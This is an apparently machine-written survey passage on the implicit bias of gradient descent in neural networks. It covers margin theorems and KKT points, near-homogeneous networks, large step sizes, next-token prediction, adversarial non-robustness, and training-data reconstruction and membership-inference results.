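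The constant in the denominator of Adam's update, usually 10⁻⁸, eventually exceeds the shrinking gradients, and Adam then behaves like gradient descent. Tsilivis and colleagues observed this on MNIST, where the ℓ∞ margin first rose under Adam and later fell while the Euclidean margin slowly rose. The change came only when the loss was below about 10⁻⁷, long after accuracy had stopped changing. For a run of ordinary length, the behaviour before the limit may therefore describe the trained network better than the limit itself.

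### Biases and residual connections

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to networks that are only nearly homogeneous. In such a network, the error in Euler's identity θ·∇Φ = LΦ may grow with the weight norm ‖θ‖, but at least one power more slowly than ‖θ‖^L. The output and its gradient must also grow no faster than those of a homogeneous network. Biases, residual connections and smooth activations such as GELU satisfy this definition, as do networks built from them.

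Take a ReLU neuron with a linear skip connection,

Φ(θ; x) = a max(0, w·x) + v·x,

and inputs of length at most 1. With L = 2, the error in Euler's identity is v·x, which is at most ‖θ‖. For this network, the separability condition becomes

ℒ(θ) < e^(−‖θ‖)

at some time in training. Without the skip connection, it would be ℒ(θ) < 1. At ‖θ‖ = 5, the loss must be below 0.0067. The stronger condition ensures that the main term a max(0, w·x) classifies every example correctly without help from the skip connection. Training can meet it because the main term grows like ‖θ‖² and the correction only like ‖θ‖.

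Once the condition holds, a corrected version of the smoothed margin keeps rising, the loss goes to zero and the direction of the weights converges. If the network is also continuously differentiable and its gradient approaches that of a homogeneous network, the limit is a KKT point of the max-margin problem for the homogenized network

Φ_H(θ; x) = lim Φ(rθ; x)/r^L as r goes to infinity.

In the example, Φ_H is a max(0, w·x), without the skip connection. A residual network likewise loses its identity connections, biases after the first layer disappear, and GELU becomes ReLU. The theorem therefore describes the trained network using the margin problem of a simpler network. Drabik and colleagues' result that a skip connection can make every KKT point a global optimum does not carry over, because the limiting problem lacks the skip connection their proof needs. For networks with ReLU neurons,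 which are not continuously differentiable, Cai and colleagues prove that the direction converges but not that it is a KKT direction.

They also prove a version for gradient descent with any fixed step size, for networks whose output is twice differentiable, provided the loss first falls below a threshold inversely proportional to the step size. Standard transformers, the networks behind language models, use normalization layers and softmax attention, neither of which satisfies the definition of near-homogeneity.

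### Steps too large for the classical theory

The classical guarantee that gradient descent lowers the loss holds only for step sizes below 2/β, where β bounds how fast the gradient changes. Neural networks often train near or beyond this limit, and their loss rises and falls as they do. Nguyen and colleagues followed their three-example classifier, max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + g, exactly in this regime.

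As long as the weights stay in the region |w| > |b|, where training converges to the best margin, the loss approaches 5/(ηt) for any constant step size η. A step size of at most |w|/2 at the start is enough to keep them there, and this can exceed the classical limit. Since |w| grows, the step size can grow with it. A step size of |w|/4 leads to the same direction, and the loss falls faster by a factor of order ln t.

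With still larger steps, the loss can spike and then become tiny. From w = 0.2, b = 0.1 and g = −0.1 with η = 256, the loss goes from 1.9 to 96 after one step and to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ after two. But the weights are then about (231, −38, −160), with a normalized margin of 0.11, while the best value is 0.45. The decision boundary is at |x| = 0.86 instead of 0.5. The gradient is so small that raising the smallest output by 1 would take about 10¹¹ more steps. The theorem still guarantees the best direction in the limit, but no real run would get near it.

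Steps that are too large can also push the weights into the region where both neurons are permanently inactive. If the two neurons have independent input weights, even gradient flow can leave the good region, and Nguyen and colleagues prove convergence of the loss only from starts close to the max-margin direction. They also trained 16-neuron networks to distinguish the digits 3 and 5. Of 30 runs, 23 fitted the data and the other seven ended with every hidden neuron inactive.

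### Whether language models meet the separability assumption

All these limit theorems assume that the network has fitted its training data. Language models are pretrained to predict each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Thrampoulidis (2024) points out in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* that this differs from ordinary classification, because an image usually has one label, while the same context can recur in a corpus with different continuations.

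Suppose a context occurs four times, followed by "doctor" three times and "lawyer" once. The lowest total loss any model can reach on these four occurrences is 2.25, which it gets by giving the words probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. This one context violates the separability assumption, which requires every prediction to be right. The max-margin problem then has no solution, because no weights satisfy its constraints.

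Measured losses are far above those of a network that has memorized nearly everything else, though one could imagine a network large enough to do so, since long contexts rarely recur. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) evaluates 77 public models on web text from August 2026 and fits the loss as a constant plus a term that shrinks with model size. It estimates the constant, the loss that no increase in size would remove, at about 0.32 nats (natural-log units) per byte, with a plausible range of 0.26 to 0.33. At that floor, a model gives a four-byte token a probability of about 28% on average, and the total loss on a million bytes of text is about 320,000, while the separability threshold is below 1. According to the fits, halving the excess over the floor takes 9 to 38 times as many parameters, depending on the model family.

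This floor applies to text the models have not seen. Training loss can be lower on passages a model has memorized, but a model typically sees most of its pretraining corpus only about once, so its loss on the corpus also stays far from zero. Language-model pretraining therefore does not meet the assumption, and the margin theorems do not apply to it. The weights need not grow without limit, and the theorems do not show which weights training reaches among the many with similar loss, or how close that loss is to the lowest the network could achieve.

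Thrampoulidis shows what can replace the margin result in a simple case. He fixes the context vectors and trains only the final linear layer, which turns them into token scores. The loss can then approach its lower bound, the entropy of the data, if some weights reproduce the observed frequencies of the tokens that follow each context and some weights separate these tokens from all those that never follow it.

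Gradient descent then converges in one part of the weight space to finite values that match the frequencies, so that the score of "doctor" exceeds that of "lawyer" by ln 3. In the remaining directions, the weights grow without limit, and their direction approaches that of the solution to a max-margin problem between tokens that follow a context and tokens that do not. This problem is convex, so the solution is a global optimum. Linearly independent context vectors would guarantee both conditions, but they require at least as many dimensions as there are distinct contexts, far more than any language model has. Language models also train the context vectors, which makes the problem non-convex again.

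A large model fine-tuned on a small dataset may fit every token, and so meet the separability assumption, if no context recurs in the data with different continuations. The theorem of Cai and colleagues would still not cover a standard transformer, because of its softmax attention and normalization layers.

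## Conclusions that need only a KKT point

Where the margin theorems apply, they guarantee only a KKT point, but some conclusions about trained networks need nothing more. These conclusions start from the third KKT condition, the stationarity equation

θ = λ_1 y_1 ∇Φ(θ; x_1) + … + λ_n y_n ∇Φ(θ; x_n),

in which only examples on the margin can have positive multipliers. In a two-layer network, the part of the equation for neuron j is

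w_j = a_j (λ_1 y_1 g_1j x_1 + … + λ_n y_n g_nj x_n),

where g_ij is the slope of the nonlinearity at neuron j's input on example i. Each neuron's weight vector is therefore a combination of training inputs. The global optimum is also a KKT point, so whatever follows from these conditions holds for the best network as well as for a poor limit of training.

### Leaky ReLU networks on nearly orthogonal data

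In *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) studied two-layer leaky ReLU networks with m hidden neurons and slope s for negative inputs. Gradient flow trains only the first layer, and each output weight stays at 1/√m or −1/√m. When the n training inputs have equal length, the main assumption is that their squared length is at least 3n/s³ times the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs.

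Under this assumption, every KKT point puts every example exactly on the margin. All neurons with positive output weights share one input weight vector, and all neurons with negative output weights share another, so the weight matrix has rank at most 2. The decision boundary is linear, and the KKT point is the unique global optimum of the max-margin problem.

The proof first bounds the multipliers. If one were too large, the output on its example would exceed 1, and the fourth KKT condition would force that multiplier to be zero. If one were too small, its example would have a margin below 1. Because the multipliers are all positive and of similar size and the inputs are nearly orthogonal, the inner product w_j·x_i depends mostly on the term for x_i. A neuron with a positive output weight must therefore have a positive inner product with every positive example and a negative inner product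 with every negative one. All such neurons have the same slopes g_ij, so the stationarity equation gives them the same weights. The remaining problem is convex because the activation patterns are fixed.

The network now acts as φ(v·x) − φ(u·x), where φ is the leaky ReLU and v and u are the combined weights of the two groups. This output always has the same sign as (v − u)·x, so the decision boundary is linear. If v·x and u·x are both positive, the output is (v − u)·x, and if both are negative, it is s(v − u)·x. If they have opposite signs, the output and (v − u)·x both have the sign of v·x.

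Frei and colleagues also proved that gradient flow reaches the separability threshold on such data from any starting point, so this result does not need to assume that it does. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) shows that if gradient descent on a leaky ReLU network has a limiting direction, that direction is again a KKT point.

Even here, the best parameters need not give the best linear classifier. One example has two perpendicular inputs of length 1 with opposite labels, s = 0.1, three neurons with positive output weights and one with a negative output weight. Solving the KKT conditions gives a boundary 0.63 from the nearer input, while the max-margin line is 0.71 from both. With two neurons of each sign, the boundaries coincide.

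A linear boundary helps if the true rule is linear, as with two Gaussian clusters, one for each label. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) uses the same approach to study when networks can fit noisy labels and still predict well. But the inputs may instead form four clusters, around μ_1 and −μ_1 with label +1 and around μ_2 and −μ_2 with label −1, where μ_1 and μ_2 are perpendicular and equally long. Every linear classifier is then wrong on half of new inputs. In high enough dimension, the theorem also applies to this data, so gradient flow from any initialization fits the training set perfectly but ends with a test error of 50%.

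The assumption requires roughly 400,000 dimensions for ten Gaussian inputs and s = 1/2. It also excludes ordinary ReLUs, for which s = 0. Frei and colleagues conjecture that some of the properties fail in that case.

They tested the low-rank prediction on ordinary ReLU networks with 512 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 images for up to a million steps. They measured the stable rank, which discounts directions in which the weight matrix is small. With the default initialization it never fell below 74, while with initial weights 50 times smaller it dropped to 3.25. Accuracy was about the same. So the rank at a realistic stopping time depended on the initialization, even though the initialization doesn't affect the limit in the theorem.

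### Networks that small changes can fool

The stationarity equation can also prove something unwelcome. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, considered two-layer ReLU networks with biases and n training inputs of length √d, with a fixed share of each label. If p is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different inputs, they assume that

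n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)).

At every KKT point, whatever the width, there is then a single vector z that reverses the network's classification of every training example when subtracted from the positive examples or added to the negative ones. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/n), while the inputs have length √d.

The vector z is a multiple of y_1 x_1 + … + y_n x_n. By the stationarity equation, w_j is a_j times a combination of the same vectors y_i x_i with non-negative coefficients. Since the x_i are nearly orthogonal, w_j·z has the sign of a_j or is zero. Subtracting z from a network input therefore never raises the input to a neuron with a positive output weight or lowers the input to one with a negative output weight. Each of the n terms adds to this effect, but the sum of n nearly perpendicular vectors of length √d is only about √(nd) long, so with more examples a shorter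 step has the same effect.

Robust networks exist for the same data once the width is at least n. Consider d perpendicular inputs x_i of length √d, half of them with each label. A network can use one neuron per input,

max(0, 2x_i·x/d − 1),

with output weight y_i. The bias of −1 keeps the neuron off for all the other inputs, and no change shorter than √d/2 can reverse an answer. The neurons max(0, x_i·x/d) fit the data equally well without a bias, but a change of length 2.8 turns an output of +1 into −1, whatever d is.

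For d = 10,000, the robust network tolerates changes of length up to 50. But its smallest possible squared norm is about 20,000, compared with 200 for the network without biases, because the biases add to the norm. Training need not end at either network, but the comparison illustrates why a large margin in parameter space can conflict with robustness. Finding the global optimum of the margin problem would not help, since the theorem also applies to the optimum. However, Smorodinsky and colleagues cite a result by Min and Vidal that gradient flow does find robust networks on clustered data if the neurons use a polynomial version of ReLU.

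For random inputs in 10,000 dimensions, the assumption allows only about a dozen examples. However, it has to hold only for the examples on the margin, and the effect seems to occur with far more examples than the assumption allows. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir trained networks on random inputs with random labels, using up to d^1.5 examples in d dimensions, with d up to 1,000. At least 92% of the examples ended on the margin, and shifting these along a single direction, by much less than √d, reversed the network's answers on all of them. The results were almost the same for network widths from 100 to 8,000.

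To get close to a KKT point, they raised the step size by 10% every 100 iterations and trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. The outputs on the margin examples still differed, so they counted an example as on the margin if its output was within 10% of the smallest. Lowering the loss from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³⁰ reduces the slack δ in Lyu and Li's approximate KKT conditions only about fivefold.

### What the weights reveal about the training data

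The stationarity equation ties the weights to particular training examples, so someone who has the weights can search for inputs and multipliers that satisfy it. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) did this for classifiers with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, each trained on 500 images. For CIFAR-10 colour images, such a network has about 4 million parameters and the 500 images consist of about 1.5 million numbers, so there are more equations than unknowns.

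They recovered dozens of slightly noisy but recognizable training images from two classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 (animals or vehicles) and one for MNIST (odd or even digits). The good reconstructions were of images on the margin, as the fourth KKT condition predicts. The classifiers had trained for a million epochs and reached a loss below 10⁻⁶, and most had started with unusually small first-layer weights. Reconstruction became harder with more training images. It also worked for a network with biases in every layer, which the margin theorem does not cover.

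*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the attack to more than two classes and found that with weight decay it also works from standard initializations. The reason may be that weight decay produces the stationarity equation directly. At a stationary point of ℒ(θ) + κ‖θ‖², the gradient of the penalty, 2κθ, cancels that of the loss, so the equation holds with

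λ_i = −ℓ′(q_i)/(2κ), where q_i = y_i Φ(θ; x_i).

This holds at finite weights and does not require a homogeneous network. Every example has a positive multiplier, but for the logistic loss the multiplier shrinks exponentially as q_i grows.

However, the equation alone does not identify the training set. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that infinitely many other datasets satisfy it too. In a two-layer network, one can replace an example x_1 by the two points x_1 + ν and x_1 − ν, each with half the multiplier. If both points switch on the same neurons as x_1, their gradients average to the gradient at x_1 and the weighted sum does not change. If the training inputs do not span the whole space, as 500 images of 3,072 numbers each cannot, one can choose ν perpendicular to all of them. Every w_j is a combination of training inputs, so w_j·ν = 0 and no neuron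 switches on or off however long ν is. The false examples can therefore be arbitrarily far from the real ones.

Something else must therefore favour the real images. Haim and colleagues penalized pixel values outside the normal range, and Refael and colleagues found that attacks recovered the data less well when the attacker knew less about its range. The two papers also differ on long training. Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions from networks trained for longer, while Refael and colleagues report that networks closer to a KKT point are less vulnerable to reconstruction. Haim and colleagues' use of the pixel range may explain the difference.

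Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a given example was in the training set. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) starts from a pool of candidate examples that includes the training data. Since the inputs are known, the KKT stationarity equation is linear in the multipliers, and its solution, if one exists, is unique when the candidates' gradients are linearly independent. Training examples should then receive larger multipliers than the others.

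The experiment used ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on 25,000 examples, which were hidden in pools of 80,000. The attacker knew the weights but not the training settings. The table gives the percentage of training examples that each method identified at two false positive rates. LiRA, the strongest competing method in this test, trains many models to imitate the target.

| Images | ImpMIA, 0.01% false | LiRA, 0.01% false | ImpMIA, none false | LiRA, none false |
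|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.76 | 0.55 | 1.41 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.86 | 7.90 | 5.26 | 2.36 |
| CINIC-10 | 5.32 | 2.27 | 2.47 | 0.66 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack identified about 690 of the 25,000 training examples with about five false positives. When the attacker knew the training settings, LiRA did better, with 7.59% against 3.67% on CINIC-10 at the 0.01% rate. With only a tenth of the training set in the pool, the two methods performed about equally.

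The results are only indirect evidence that real networks satisfy the stationarity equation. ResNet-18 is not homogeneous, and the attack worked slightly better without weight decay, so neither derivation of the equation fully explains the attack's success. Golbari and colleagues also fit separate multipliers for each block of about 150,000 parameters, whereas a KKT point has one set for the whole network. Large multipliers for training examples show that the weights contain information about those examples, but not that the weighted sum of gradients reproduces the weights.

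### Overlapping Gaussian classes

Cohen, Oz and Levi (2024), in *Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions*, used the stationarity equation more loosely, to suggest why networks come close to the classifier with the lowest possible error on new inputs. Their two classes are Gaussian with the same mean but different covariance matrices C_A and C_B. The optimal classifier compares a quadratic function of the input, whose matrix is proportional to C_B⁻¹ − C_A⁻¹, with a threshold.

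Two-layer networks with the nonlinearity z², trained on inputs with 100 coordinates, produced outputs that closely matched the best classifier. One explanation assumes that every example lies on the margin with the same multiplier λ. Solving the stationarity equation numerically under this assumption also gives an approximation to the best classifier.

The numerical match is not a proof. With N examples per class and equal multipliers, the equation for a neuron becomes

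w_j = 2 a_j λN (S_A − S_B) w_j,

where S_A and S_B are the covariance matrices of the training examples. Each w_j must therefore be an eigenvector of S_A − S_B. The best classifier uses the difference of the inverses, which in general has different eigenvectors, and the equation does not determine which eigenvectors of S_A − S_B the network uses.

The margin assumption is also doubtful. A quadratic form in 100 variables has 5,050 coefficients, too few to give 100,000 random examples exactly the same margin. One of the networks reached a training accuracy of only 91%, so it did not meet the separability assumption of the margin theorems. The experiments are evidence that these networks learn nearly optimal rules, but no one has shown that the KKT conditions are the reason.

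### Where the largest margin matters

Bounds on the error for new inputs often depend on the margin, and it matters which margin one inserts. Consider two-layer ReLU networks on inputs of length at most R, and fix a number B before seeing the data. A standard argument from learning theory shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of n training examples, every network with ‖θ‖² ≤ B and a margin of at least 1 on all of them has an error rate on new inputs of at most

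2BR/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The bound holds for all such networks at once, regardless of how training found the network. To use it, one scales the trained network to margin 1 and inserts its squared norm, which is 1/γ, where γ is the normalized margin the network achieved. B must be fixed in advance, but one can apply the bound to B = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, dividing δ among them. This at most doubles the first term and adds a little to the second.

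Using the largest possible margin in the bound instead would require a proof that training reaches it. In the two-neuron ReLU example with inputs (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01), the trained network has squared norm 200 and the best one has about 4. With R = 1 and 10,000 examples, the first term is 0.08 for the best network. That figure doesn't apply to the trained network, whose first term is 4, too large to be a useful bound on an error rate.

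The bound that uses the achieved margin requires neither a KKT point nor infinite training time. Lyu and Li prove that, under gradient flow, the smoothed margin never decreases once the loss is below the separability threshold. Measuring it once at that point therefore gives a lower bound on the margin, and an upper bound on the error, for all later times.

The achieved margin cannot predict the error before training. For example, the advantage over lazy training that Wei and colleagues prove holds at the global minimum of the penalized loss, and it extends to a trained network only if training gets close enough to that minimum.

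The claim that training finds the smallest-norm or sparsest predictor also needs global optimality, since the ℓ1 norm at a KKT point of a depth-2 diagonal network can exceed the smallest by any factor. For a diagonal network, one can measure this gap by solving a linear program for the smallest ℓ1 norm with margin 1. Deep ReLU networks have no comparably easy calculation, so one can report the norm that training reached but usually not how far it is from the smallest.
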